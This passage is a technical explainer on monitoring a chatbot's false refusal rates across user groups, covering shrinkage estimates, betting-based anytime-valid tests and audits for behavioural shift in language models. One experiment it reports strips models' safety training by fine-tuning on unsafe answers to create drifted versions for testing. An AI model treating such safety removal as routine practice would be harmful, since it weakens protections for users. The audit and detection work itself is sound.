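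The team found no detectable variation between groups in the false negative rate. They attributed this to small samples and did not conclude that the groups were equal. Likewise, when a monitor estimates the between-group variance as zero, the samples may be too small to show a difference.

They also examined speech recognition systems from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, using 4,282 audio clips from 105 speakers. All five made the most errors for Black men. When the team treated every clip as independent, they found evidence that race and sex had a combined effect beyond their separate effects. When they averaged each speaker's clips first, that evidence disappeared, but the separate effects remained.

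Chatbot conversations cluster in the same way, so the n in n/(n + k) should be the effective sample size. In the earlier example, where 400 conversations were worth about 180 independent ones, a k of 100 would give the group's own data a weight of 64% instead of 80%. An operator who uses the raw count will shrink the group's estimate too little and mistake one user's bad luck for a problem across the group.

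### Typical and atypical patients in clinical trials

Drug trials show more clearly who gains and who loses from shrinkage, because researchers often check whether a treatment works in 20 or more subgroups. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues, 2024) simulated trials with 1,000 patients and 25 subgroups. It measured the drug's effect with the hazard ratio, which is the rate of disease progression or death on the new drug divided by the rate on the old one. A subgroup counted as typical if its true ratio was within about 10% of the overall ratio.

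Their preferred method used a horseshoe prior, a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. It pulls small differences strongly towards zero but lets a large one stand if the data support it. The table gives errors on the logarithm of the hazard ratio, where 0.13 is a difference of about 14%:

| Estimate | Typical error, typical subgroups | Typical error, atypical subgroups | Bias, atypical subgroups |
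|---|---|---|---|
| Each subgroup separately | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Horseshoe shrinkage | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Overall result for everyone | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Shrinkage cut the error by more than a third for the 121 typical subgroups. For the 29 atypical ones, it barely changed the size of the error but made it systematic by pulling the estimates towards the overall result. Coverage was 96% for typical subgroups and 89% for atypical ones, with a low of 78%.

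Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, compared different strengths of shrinkage. In one scenario the drug worked well overall but did nothing for a subgroup with 30% of the patients. This is how the methods performed for that subgroup:

| Method | Average estimated hazard ratio (truth: 1.00) | Coverage | Named it as the worst subgroup |
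|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 1.00 | 95% | 51% |
| Normal prior, wide | 0.91 | 93% | 63% |
| Normal prior, narrow | 0.80 | 82% | 67% |
| Horseshoe prior, wide | 0.83 | 81% | 65% |
| Horseshoe prior, narrow | 0.79 | 73% | 65% |

Shrinkage made the drug look somewhat effective in this subgroup, where it was useless, but it also made the subgroup easier to pick out. Without shrinkage, a smaller subgroup often had the worst result by chance. Shrinkage pulled the estimates for small subgroups closer to the overall average than the estimate for this fairly large one, which then stood out. If the drug had failed in the smallest subgroup instead, shrinkage might have made the ranking worse.

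Not every kind of shrinkage helps. In the same 2024 scenario, ridge regression, which shrinks large differences as well as small ones, identified the right subgroup only 20% of the time. In a second simulation, from 2026, the horseshoe models found the worst subgroup in about 90% of trials, against 77% to 79% for models with normal priors. But the horseshoe models also adjusted for more patient characteristics, and with the same adjustment the models with normal priors reached 87% to 89%.

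### Following groups over time

A monitor needs to know whether a group's rate is changing, so the model has to include time. One simple version separates a trend shared by all groups from each group's own path around it:

p(g,t) = μ(t) + d(g,t), with d(g,t) = d(g,t−1) + step

Here μ(t) is the shared trend and d(g,t) is the group's distance from it. The steps are random with mean zero and standard deviation ω, the typical size of a group's weekly drift. In practice one would model the logit of p to keep rates between 0 and 1. If an update makes the chatbot worse for everybody, conversations from all groups help to estimate the fall in μ(t), so the estimates reflect it quickly even for groups with little data.

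With the trend held steady, the estimate for one group changes each week by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + K × (this week's rate − old estimate),

where K = P/(P + r²). P is the variance of the error one would expect in the old estimate by now, including the latest step, and r is the standard error of this week's rate. This is shrinkage again, but towards the group's own past. If r is always 2 points, K settles at a value that depends on ω:

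| Usual weekly drift (ω) | Weight on the new week (K) | Weeks to register half of a sudden jump | Typical fluctuation when nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 5% | 14 | 0.3 points |
| 0.5 points | 22% | 3 | 0.7 points |
| 2 points | 62% | 1 | 1.3 points |

Suppose ω is 0.5 points and one group's false refusal rate jumps from 4% to 12%. On average, the estimate reaches 5.8% after one week and 8.2% after three, and takes nine weeks to pass 11%. It lags because the model was fitted to quiet weeks, when groups' rates changed slowly, so it counts most of the first week's rise as noise. A fault that lasted only four days, as the length limit in Claude Code did, would barely change the estimate.

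A jump in one group also shifts the shared trend, so the other groups may seem to get slightly worse and the affected group may seem less unusual. Many models pull each group's distance from the trend towards zero as well, in which case the affected group's estimate may never reach its true level.

The operator can allow larger steps in weeks when it changes the model, the system prompt or the servers. This speeds up detection after known changes but makes those weeks' estimates noisier. It also relies on someone recognising which changes matter, and Anthropic did not at first recognise that the traffic change of August 2025 did. Yavuz and Kaplan suggest letting the amount of borrowing adapt when a policy change or other break falls between rounds of tests, but they leave this to future work.

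### When shrinkage hides the group that needs attention

The main objection to shrinkage is that it pulls a group's estimate towards the overall average most strongly when the group has little data, and that may be the group the operator is most worried about. In GALLIUM, a lymphoma trial with 1,202 patients, the hazard ratio for low-risk patients was 1.17, which suggests that the new treatment was worse for them. Every shrinkage model that Wolbers and colleagues tried in 2026 gave a ratio between 0.68 and 0.89, which suggests a benefit. The unshrunk estimate was based on only 40 events, and its interval ran from 0.63 to 2.19, so it may well have been due to chance. But a reader who saw only the shrunk estimates would not know there was anything to investigate.

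Medicare, the American public health insurer, underestimated death rates after heart attacks at small hospitals as a group, because the model behind its Hospital Compare website shrank every hospital's rate towards a single average. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, examined 377,615 cases at 4,289 hospitals, with a median of 79 cases per hospital. The model placed nearly every small hospital close to the national average. Each small hospital had too few deaths to show that its own estimate was wrong, but as a group they clearly had higher death rates.

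In *On shrinkage and model extrapolation in the evaluation of clinical center performance*, Varewyck, Goetghebeur and colleagues (2014) simulated 63 Belgian cancer centres, with an average of 37 patients each, to measure how much shrinkage can weaken an alarm. With a normal prior, the alarm flagged 28.8% of the truly high-risk centres and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the acceptable ones. With a separate estimate for each centre, those rates rose to 61.5% and 8.6%. Part of the power lost to shrinkage therefore came from a stricter alarm, and an operator could recover some of it by lowering the threshold.

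If all groups have equally large samples, the formula above moves every estimate the same fraction of the way to the mean. The order of the groups stays the same, so an adjusted threshold can flag the same groups that the raw rates would. The order can change only when sample sizes differ. With k = 20 and a mean of 30%, a group of 20 with a raw rate of 60% gets an estimate of 45%, which puts it below a group of 500 with a raw rate of 50% and an estimate of 49%.

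A wider prior shrinks estimates less. In the trial where the drug failed for one subgroup, the wide normal prior reduced the bias by more than half compared with the narrow one. However, a wide prior also makes other estimates noisier. When the drug worked equally well for everyone, the typical error was 0.17 with the wide prior and 0.14 with the narrow one, compared with 0.23 without shrinkage. Heavy-tailed priors are meant to avoid this trade-off, but they shrink an unusual group less only if its data are strong enough, and a few dozen conversations seldom are. With the horseshoe, a heavy-tailed prior, coverage for the subgroup where the drug failed was at most 81%.

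George and colleagues let the average that a hospital's estimate shrinks towards depend on its number of patients, its staffing and the heart procedures it could perform. They fitted the models to two years of data and tested them on the next six months, and the new predictions no longer contradicted the general finding about small hospitals. A chatbot's operator could similarly shrink a language's estimate towards the average for languages with about as much training text. This requires knowing in advance which characteristics predict performance, and 20 groups can support only one or two such predictors. Using the wrong predictor can be as harmful as using none, as the standard model's results for Alaska show. An excellent service in a small language would look worse than it is, because its estimate would shrink towards those of poor services in other small languages. Such predictors also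 won't help with an unforeseen server fault.

**Alarms based on the probability of exceeding a tolerance.** The operator can ignore the point estimate and raise an alarm if

P(p(g) > c, given the data) > q,

where c is the highest rate it will tolerate and q is the certainty it requires. Varewyck and colleagues used a version of this rule, with a tolerance of 20% above the average risk and a required certainty of 75%. The advantage is that uncertainty about a small group counts as a reason for concern. In the school example, take c to be 40%. The group of two pupils has an estimated rate of 36% and a 35% chance of exceeding the tolerance. A group of 60 with 23 pupils below the basic level has the same estimate but only a 24% chance.

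Choosing q is difficult. Before anyone takes the test, every group already has a 16% chance of exceeding the tolerance, so an alarm set at 10% would go off for groups with no data. But if q is 95%, a group of ten pupils who all scored below the basic level would not set it off, because the probability would reach only 93%. Mistakes in the prior also affect these probabilities. If the model underestimates how much groups differ, it will underestimate the chance that a small group exceeds the tolerance.

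Two precautions take little effort and help with all of these methods. Wolbers and colleagues recommend in 2024 and again in 2026 that researchers publish shrunk estimates alongside the raw ones, so that a result like GALLIUM's stays visible. George and colleagues compare the model's combined predictions for many small hospitals with the deaths that occurred. An operator can do the same each week by adding up the false refusals that the model predicts for all its small groups and comparing the total with the number that reviewers found. This comparison can show that the model's estimates for small groups are too close to normal, though not which group is in trouble.

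## Testing for a gap between two groups while the data arrive

Shrinkage gives an operator steadier weekly estimates, but it doesn't limit how often chance alone will set off an alarm over a year. An ordinary significance test doesn't either, because its 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single look at a sample size fixed in advance. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. Unlike a psychologist, a monitor can't avoid this practice, because it has to keep testing as data arrive.

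An anytime-valid test keeps its limit on false alarms no matter how often one checks the data or when one stops. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) build such a test from a gambling game in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*.

### Betting that the groups differ

Each round uses one checked conversation from group g and one from group h. Let D be +1 if only group g's conversation ended in a false refusal, −1 if only group h's did, and 0 if both or neither did. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth K of 1. Before seeing each round's outcomes, she chooses a bet λ between −1 and 1, and her wealth then becomes

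K(t) = K(t−1) × [1 + λ(t) × D(t)].

A positive λ is a bet that group g gets more false refusals, and a negative λ is a bet that group h does. If group g's rate is higher, sensible positive bets increase the bettor's fortune in the long run. If both groups have the same rate, D averages zero and no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence of a gap.

Ville's inequality gives the size of fortune that justifies an alarm. If the groups have equal rates, then

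P(K(t) ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

With α = 5%, the alarm goes off when wealth reaches 20. A gambler who starts with 1, plays a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20. If her chance were higher, she could quit on reaching 20 and end up with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole life of the monitor. The weekly five-in-40 rule had a 67% chance of a false alarm within a year.

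Suppose an operator is checking harmless questions about weapons, which a chatbot often refuses, and the gambler always bets 0.5 on group g:

| Round | Group g | Group h | D | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refused | Answered | +1 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.50 |
| 2 | Answered | Answered | 0 | 1.50 × 1 = 1.50 |
| 3 | Refused | Answered | +1 | 1.50 × 1.5 = 2.25 |
| 4 | Answered | Refused | −1 | 2.25 × 0.5 = 1.13 |
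| 5 | Refused | Answered | +1 | 1.13 × 1.5 = 1.69 |
| 6 | Refused | Answered | +1 | 1.69 × 1.5 = 2.53 |

The chatbot refused group g four times and group h once, but her wealth is only 2.53, and the alarm goes off at 20. She would need six more wins in a row to set it off. When refusals are rare, most rounds don't change her wealth. If the chatbot refuses each group 4% of the time, D is zero in 92% of rounds.

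Her wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops, if there is no gap. If the operator has to stop for good before the alarm, Chugg and colleagues allow one last test, in which the operator draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and declares a gap if wealth is at least U/α. At α = 0.05, a final wealth of 5 has a 25% chance of counting as a detection. The operator can do this only once, so it doesn't help if the monitor will keep running.

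The guarantee also requires that D average zero given everything the gambler has already seen. Including several conversations from one user can break this condition. If a user is stuck on a faulty server, the gambler could see one bad answer and bet profitably on that user's next conversation, even if both groups had equally many such users. Checking only one conversation per user avoids the problem.

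### Choosing the size of the bet

A gambler who bets too little gains slowly, and one who bets too much loses heavily in bad rounds. The best fixed bet depends on the true rates, which nobody knows, so Chugg and colleagues let her learn from past rounds with a method called the online Newton step. Chen and Wang (2025), in *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, give the same rule with consistent signs (the signs in Chugg and colleagues' printed formula don't match their wealth equation). In the notation used here, it is

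λ(t+1) = λ(t) + 2.22 × b(t)/a(t), kept between −0.5 and 0.5,

where b(t) = D(t)/[1 + λ(t)D(t)] and a(t) is 1 plus the sum of all the squared b's so far. A win for group g pushes the bet up and a loss pushes it down. The steps get smaller as a(t) grows.

If the gambler starts with a bet of zero, her bets over the six rounds above are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.19 and 0.15. The loss in round 4 makes b equal to −2 and a equal to 6.44, so her bet in round 5 is 0.5 − 2.22 × 2/6.44, or −0.19. That bet is in the wrong direction, and she ends with 0.70 instead of 2.53. Bad bets like these slow detection, but they can't cause extra false alarms, because no bet is profitable on average when the groups are equal.

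The rule caps bets at 0.5 because a gambler who staked everything could go broke in one round and never recover. Chen and Wang argue that this is too cautious when the differences are small. Their alternative allows bets of almost 1 but adds a penalty that rises steeply near the limit. It reached a decision sooner in their simulations and in tests on detecting machine-written text.

### How long detection takes

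If the true gap is Δ, Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number of rounds before the alarm is at most of the order of

(1/Δ²) × log[1/(Δ²α)].

Halving the gap therefore makes detection take a little over four times as long. The bound is useless as a forecast, because the constants from the paper's proof give about 735,000 rounds for a gap of four points and α = 5%.

One can get a more realistic figure from the growth of the gambler's wealth. Suppose the rates are 8% in group g and 4% in group h. Then D is +1 in 7.68% of rounds and −1 in 3.68%, and the best fixed bet is (7.68 − 3.68)/(7.68 + 3.68), or 0.35. With this bet, the logarithm of her wealth grows by an average of

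0.0768 × ln(1.35) + 0.0368 × ln(0.65) ≈ 0.0072 per round.

The alarm requires ln(20), about 3.0, so a gambler who already knows the right bet needs a little over 400 rounds on average. That is close to the 435 conversations per group that a single planned test needs for 80% power. But a real gambler has to learn the right bet as she goes, which takes longer.

### Uneven sampling and changing populations

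Reviewers may not pick conversations evenly. For example, they may spend half their time on conversations that users rated badly, even if those make up only a tenth of the group's traffic. Chugg and colleagues correct for this by weighting each outcome by

w = share of this kind of conversation in traffic / its share of the sample.

The badly rated conversations get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the others get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The gambler bets on the difference between weighted outcomes, scaled down so that no result can push her into debt. The scaling depends on the largest weight, and doubling that weight quadruples the bound on detection time. Sampling some conversations too often does little harm by itself, but the test becomes extremely slow if reviewers very rarely sample a common kind, and the method fails if they never sample some kind. When the traffic shares are estimates, the operator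 also needs a limit on their error, and a looser limit slows the test further.

The same game works when the users or the model change. The false alarm limit still holds if both groups' rates rise and fall, as long as the two rates are equal in every round. If a gap opens at round n and stays open, the test will eventually detect it.

Detection can still take a long time, though. The proof allows for a delay as long as the quiet period before the gap opened, because a(t) has grown by then and the gambler changes her bets slowly. In one of Chen and Wang's simulations, a gap opened after 300 rounds. After another 200 rounds, average wealth under the online Newton step still hadn't reached the strictest thresholds, while average wealth under their own methods had reached all of them.

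An operator could start a new game every week and give each one a share of the initial stake. If a gap opened in week 30, the bets in that week's new game would not be based on data from before the gap. But if the stake is split evenly over a year, each game has to grow 52 times as much to set off the alarm.

A gap may close before it sets off the alarm. The length limit in Claude Code lasted four days. An operator checking 40 conversations a week from a small group would see about 23 in that time.

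### Comparison with repeated ordinary tests

Chugg and colleagues tried the method on three standard datasets. A model that predicted credit card defaults had a gap of 3.4 percentage points between people with and without a university education. A model that predicted public health insurance coverage from US census data had a gap of 9 points between people with and without vision problems. (The main text gives this gap as about 1.1, which is impossible for predictions between 0 and 1, but the appendix gives 0.09.) A third model, for synthetic health insurance data, gave men an average risk of 23.5% and women 17.4%.

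One study compared a betting test with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how large a gap chance would produce. In one version, the auditor ran the permutation test on each new batch of data at the same significance level. It sometimes finished before the betting test, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. In the other version, the auditor halved the permitted false alarm rate with every batch. This kept false alarms under control while the data were stable but was slower than the betting test. Across 300 runs at each setting, the betting test almost always detected the gap soonest for a given false alarm rate.

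They also ran a fair model for 400 rounds and then replaced it with the unfair census model. Even the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded their 10% limit on the false alarm rate, because shuffling is valid only if the order of the data doesn't matter. The betting test stayed within that limit.

The halving rule is a weak baseline, however, because by the tenth batch it leaves a thousandth of the original 5%, which makes a gap that appears late very hard to detect. Chugg and colleagues deliberately leave out other sequential tests and refer readers to earlier work for that comparison. Their results are a good reason to stop repeating ordinary tests, but they don't show that betting is the best replacement.

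### Allowing for a tolerance

Given enough data, the test above will detect even a gap too small to matter. To ignore gaps up to a tolerance ε, Chugg and colleagues have the gambler split her money between two games, with the payoffs

1 + λ(D − ε) and 1 + λ(−D − ε).

One game tests for a gap against group g and the other for a gap against group h. Each game starts with a wealth of 1, and the alarm goes off if wealth in either reaches 2/α. Detection time now depends on 1/(Δ − ε)², so a two-point tolerance roughly quadruples the bound for a four-point gap.

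These games are valid tests only if λ is never negative. If the true gap is zero, D − ε is negative on average, so a gambler with a negative λ would tend to win money even though the system is well within tolerance. The paper's range of bets includes negative ones, so anyone implementing this version should exclude them.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, use a test that can also end with a verdict that the system complies. After each query to the model, they compute

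Λ = log(best fit to the data with a gap above the tolerance / best fit with a gap within it).

"Best fit" means the highest probability of the observed results under any pair of group rates. The verdict is "violation" if Λ rises to 2.77 and "compliance" if it falls to −1.56. There is no verdict if neither happens within 4,000 queries or before the test cases run out.

They audited neural networks that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with a tolerance of five points between men and women. The data came from the American Community Survey (ACS) and an older census dataset called Adult. Statistical parity compares how often the model predicts a high income for each sex. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people who really have a high income. Each row of the table covers 20 runs:

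| Data and measure | True gap (points) | Average queries | Correct verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, statistical parity | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| Adult, statistical parity | 17.1 | 215 | 100% | 0% |
| ACS, statistical parity | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| ACS, statistical parity | 8.9 | 2,412 | 70% | 30% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 8.2 | 2,492 | 30% | 70% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |
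| ACS, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| ACS, equal opportunity | 0.9 | 1,257 | 90% | 0% |

The sequential test needed about 200 queries to reach a verdict on large gaps, but it often used up the budget without a verdict when the gap was near the tolerance. A fixed test that used all the available queries was right in 95% to 100% of runs. But in the two Adult rows for equal opportunity, the fixed test used all 3,362 high earners in the pool. The true gap was calculated from those same people, so the test could hardly have been wrong.

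The audit needed 708 queries instead of 2,349 when it used the model's raw scores rather than its yes-or-no predictions. But an audit of raw scores tests for a gap in average scores, which is not the same as a gap in decisions. Using raw scores also gave no consistent advantage when testing for equal opportunity.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues attribute the difficulty of equal opportunity mainly to its smaller pool of cases, but closeness to the tolerance probably matters at least as much. The 7.5-point gap exceeds the tolerance by 2.5 points, and the 9.2-point gap by 4.2. Under the 1/(Δ − ε)² rule, detecting the smaller gap should take nearly three times as many queries, or about 6,600, which is more than the pool contained.

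Live monitoring requires an extra step that this experiment avoided. The researchers already knew who the high earners were and queried only them, but a chatbot's operator who wants to measure the false refusal rate on harmless security questions first has to find such questions. If they make up a tenth of conversations, 40 random checks will turn up about four.

The two boundaries don't give an exact guarantee either. They come from a classical test of one fully specified hypothesis against another, but here the test picks the best-fitting rates after seeing the data. For example, suppose that half the men and half the women get a positive prediction, and that the first five queries cover three men and two women. There is a 6.25% chance that everyone of one sex gets a positive prediction and nobody of the other does. Λ is then already 3.1, so the audit declares a violation after five queries.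 Pitsiorlas and colleagues say they treat the boundaries as working rules. False verdicts were rare in their experiments, but the audit wrongly rejected the model with a 0.9-point gap in two of 20 runs.

### The smaller group sets the pace

The gambler can bet only when both groups have a new outcome. If one group is much larger, Chugg and colleagues average its outcomes since the last bet. In the example with 20 user groups, each checked conversation from a small group would be compared with the average of about 31 from the largest group. Because that average is much less noisy than a single conversation, a gambler who knew the true rates would need about 240 conversations from the small group to detect a doubling from 4% to 8%, instead of more than 400. Collecting 240 would take six weeks at 40 a week. Without the cap of 0.5 on bets, she would need about 190.

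*Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) offers an exact alternative for yes-or-no outcomes. The data arrive in blocks, for example one conversation from the small group and 30 from the large one. The operator can use earlier results to change these numbers, but must fix them before each block starts. Turner and colleagues also reanalysed SWEPIS, a clinical trial that ended early because of harm to patients. The trial's planned analysis was not valid after an early stop, but their test would have given enough evidence after the same number of harmful events.

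Every betting strategy needs outcomes that someone has checked. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, instead use people's own reports of harm and test whether a group's share of the reports exceeds its share of users by some factor. To infer the group's risk of harm from this, the operator has to assume a limit on how readily its members report harm. For example, if a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a given harm, then its risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

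If the groups of developers and students in the earlier example were equally large, both factors would be 1.82 for the developers, so the complaints would not be evidence that developers suffered more. The method detected known disparities in vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions from a fraction of the original data. A chatbot's operator would rarely know the reporting rates well enough to rely on the method alone.

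### Sharing a false alarm budget across groups

Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm over repeated looks at one pair of groups, but testing 19 pairs creates 19 chances for a false alarm. Chugg and colleagues line the groups up, compare each with its neighbour, and raise the alarm threshold from 1/α to J/α for J comparisons. With 19 comparisons and α = 5%, the threshold is 380 instead of 20.

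Reaching 380 takes only about twice as long as reaching 20, because wealth grows exponentially and ln(380) is 5.9 while ln(20) is 3.0. In the running example, the number of conversations needed rises from 240 to about 470, or 12 weeks' worth. The crude correction for ordinary tests divided the 5% among 988 combinations of group and week, while betting divides it among only the 19 comparisons. An operator can also give a larger share of the 5% to groups that seem more at risk, as long as the shares are fixed in advance.

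For a chatbot with one dominant group, comparing every small group with the largest one is better than comparing neighbours. Both methods take the same number of games, but most comparisons between neighbours would be between two small groups. And if a group in the middle of the line got worse, the alarm wouldn't show which of the two neighbours had changed.

An operator can combine all the gamblers' fortunes instead of waiting for one gambler to reach a higher threshold. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, compare ways of doing this. Averaging the fortunes works well when few groups have a problem, and multiplying them works well when many do. Multiplying fails when only one group has a problem, because the other gamblers' losses wipe out the winnings from that group. Their balanced test puts half the stake on each method. They compared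 the methods on a medical image model with ten groups of images, eight of which had an average error of at least five points. Multiplying and the balanced test detected the problem soonest. After the researchers had corrected every group except colon endoscopy, averaging and the higher threshold were fastest, and the balanced test nearly matched them.

Multiplying fails when only one small group has a fault. It also requires the games to be independent, and they are not when every comparison uses the same large group. Averaging works in both cases and never sets off the alarm later than the raised threshold would, but it doesn't show which group has the fault.

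An operator who can investigate several groups may accept some false alarms if most of the flagged groups have real problems. The e-Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k richest games each have a wealth of at least J/(kα), and flags the groups in those games. With 19 games, a group flagged alone still needs a wealth of 380, but five flagged together need 76 each. According to *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025), the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups is at most α, even if the games depend on one another and stop at different times.

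### What silence means

If the gambler's wealth stays near 1, the groups may be equal, or there may be too little data to tell. To rule out a gap of a given size, the operator needs a separate game in which the gambler bets that the gap is smaller. Suppose the small group and everyone else both have a false refusal rate of 4%. Showing that the small group's rate is less than two percentage points higher would take about 770 conversations from that group, or 19 weeks at 40 a week.

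Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, prove a similar asymmetry for audits that search for a failing group as they go. Such an audit can detect a failure at any time, sometimes after about 20 observations. But the auditor must set a search budget in advance, and no valid test can usefully declare a pass before that budget runs out. Even then, the pass applies only to that search. In their simulations, auditors who sampled evenly across known groups often passed a system with a real fault, because they rarely sampled where the fault was.

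The quick detections also depended on large failures. In one test, a language model extracted social information from clinical notes, and its agreement with human readers ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The audit searched only for failing groups that made up at least 5% of cases, so a user group with 2% of a chatbot's traffic would have fallen below the threshold.

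## Testing whether a language model's behaviour has changed since release

A betting game used to detect a gap between two user groups can also compare two versions of one model. Richter, He and colleagues (2025) designed such a test in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. A company that keeps fine-tuning a released model could use it to check for unintended changes, and a regulator could use it to check whether a model it certified has changed, even if it can only send the model prompts.

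### Comparing the old model with the new one

The auditor sends each prompt to both the approved version (the baseline) and the current one. A scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of readers who would find it toxic. A small neural network φ turns the scores into bets, and the gambler multiplies her wealth by

[1 + φ(baseline's score) − φ(current model's score)] / e^ε.

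After each batch of prompts, the network trains on all the scores so far to find what best distinguishes the two versions. It can therefore detect a change that leaves the average score the same, for instance if most answers become milder and a few become vile. The network's output, φ, stays between −½ and ½, so the auditor's betting wealth can't fall below zero. She raises the alarm if her wealth reaches 20, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

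The tolerance for harmless change is ε. The paper measures the distance between two versions as the largest average of φ(baseline's score) − φ(current model's score) that any permitted network could reach. If that distance is at most ε, the top of the fraction averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the gambler can't expect a profit.

With a yes-or-no outcome such as a false refusal, the network receives only two possible scores. The test then becomes the simpler game with payoff 1 + λD, where D is +1 if only the current model refuses and −1 if only the baseline does. The distance is almost exactly the change in the refusal rate, so ε = 0.02 is a tolerance of about two percentage points.

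### Detection rates and false alarms

The experiments used the small open models Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Richter and colleagues removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning the model on unsafe answers, and saved ten versions along the way. They scored the answers for toxicity with Perspective API, a commercial classifier. They also tested translation into and out of French and Spanish.

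| Comparison | Runs | Prompts per run, at most | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, safety training removed | 48 per version | 2,000 | Almost 80% for the versions closest to the baseline |
| Toxicity, same model run twice | 24 per model | 4,000 | Under 5% (all false) |
| Toxicity, Llama tuned on unrelated tasks, low tolerance | 24 per version | 4,000 | 100% |
| Translation, Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B | 32 | 2,000 | Nearly all, within 100 prompts |
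| Translation, Llama 3 70B and Aya 23 35B | 10 | 600 | None |

The limit on false alarms is guaranteed mathematically, and the experiments are only a rough check on it. In one comparison, the test gave one false alarm in 72 runs, while an ordinary test repeated on every batch gave four. Four is surprisingly few for a test repeated so often, probably because two answers to the same prompt tend to score alike, which makes a test designed for unrelated samples less likely to raise false alarms.

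An update can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. All five versions of Llama tuned on unrelated tasks, which included mathematics, translation and writing code, became more toxic. One became more toxic than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less.

Choosing the tolerance, ε, is harder. The team suggests setting it to the distance measured for a change the operator considers harmless. For the large translation models, that change was adding worked examples to the prompt. This raised Llama's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 0.079 to 0.121. Aya scored 0.123, so a difference of more than half the original score passed as tolerable. The test ignores direction, so it would probably have allowed a similar fall.

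The tolerance also has an awkward effect when outcomes are rare, because the gambler pays the factor e^ε on every prompt, however little she bets. Suppose an update makes a chatbot refuse 5% of questions that it used to answer and answer 1% that it used to refuse. Refusals rise by four points. With no tolerance and the best fixed bet, the logarithm of her wealth grows by

0.05 × ln(1.67) + 0.01 × ln(0.33) ≈ 0.0146 per prompt,

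and the alarm takes about 205 prompts. A tolerance of one point subtracts 0.01 from the growth and stretches this to about 660. A tolerance of two points makes the growth negative, so she will probably never detect a rise twice as large as the tolerance. The paper's appendix argues that the best bet always makes money on average (in logarithms) when the change exceeds the tolerance, but this example contradicts it. The payoff 1 + λ(D − ε), which charges for the tolerance in proportion to the bet, avoids the problem and needs about 800 prompts.

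### Running the test for each user group

An operator can give each group its own stream of prompts, taken from the group's recent conversations or from a standard set of questions with biographies suited to the group. Each group then needs its own network and wealth. Richter and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted false alarm rate among behaviours with separate tolerances, as Chugg and colleagues divide it among comparisons. Testing three behaviours in 19 groups takes 57 tests, so dividing the rate equally raises each alarm threshold from 20 to 1,140.

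The scoring function may be noisier for some groups. When the researchers added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually detected changes just as often. So if an automated grader scores Swahili text poorly, the test will tend to detect a decline later for Swahili speakers, even if their service has deteriorated as much as everyone else's.

The grader can also change. An operator who compares new scores with the baseline's old ones may mistake a change in the grader for a change in the chatbot. It is safer to keep the baseline's answers and have the same grader score them together with the new ones. *Who Drifted* (2026) checks the grader separately with a sequential test on a stream of anchor items. On the same items, an ordinary test repeated over a rolling window raised false alarms in 75% of drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

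An alarm for one group doesn't establish uneven degradation, even if the test raises no alarm for the others, because performance may have declined for every group. If refusals rise by four points in all groups, and the operator has checked 500 prompts for one group and 100 for another, the test will often detect the rise only in the group with 500.

### Testing the change in the gap directly

The test should target the change in the gap, the same quantity as in the test with biographies. Each round produces one value of it,

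Z = group g's change − the change for everyone else,

and the gambler multiplies her wealth by 1 + λZ. Each change is +1, 0 or −1, so Z can be as low as −2 and λ can't exceed ½. With a tolerance of ε, the payoff becomes 1 + λ(Z − ε), with a slightly lower limit on λ.

Every round requires four scored answers, which an operator can collect in different ways. In the earlier invented example with 500 questions, the gap widened by 3.6 points. This table shows how long a gambler who knew the best bet would take to detect that change:

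| Data for each round | Rounds | Scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| One question, asked under both groups' biographies, to both versions | 270 | 1,080 |
| A different question from each group, each put to both versions | 375 | 1,500 |
| Four unrelated conversations, from each group before and after the update | 900 | 3,600 |

Asking the model the same question with two different user biographies takes the least work, but only replaying each group's real questions captures differences in what people ask and how they write. If the old model is no longer available, the operator has to rely on conversations from before the update. If these run out before the test reaches a result, the operator can't collect more.

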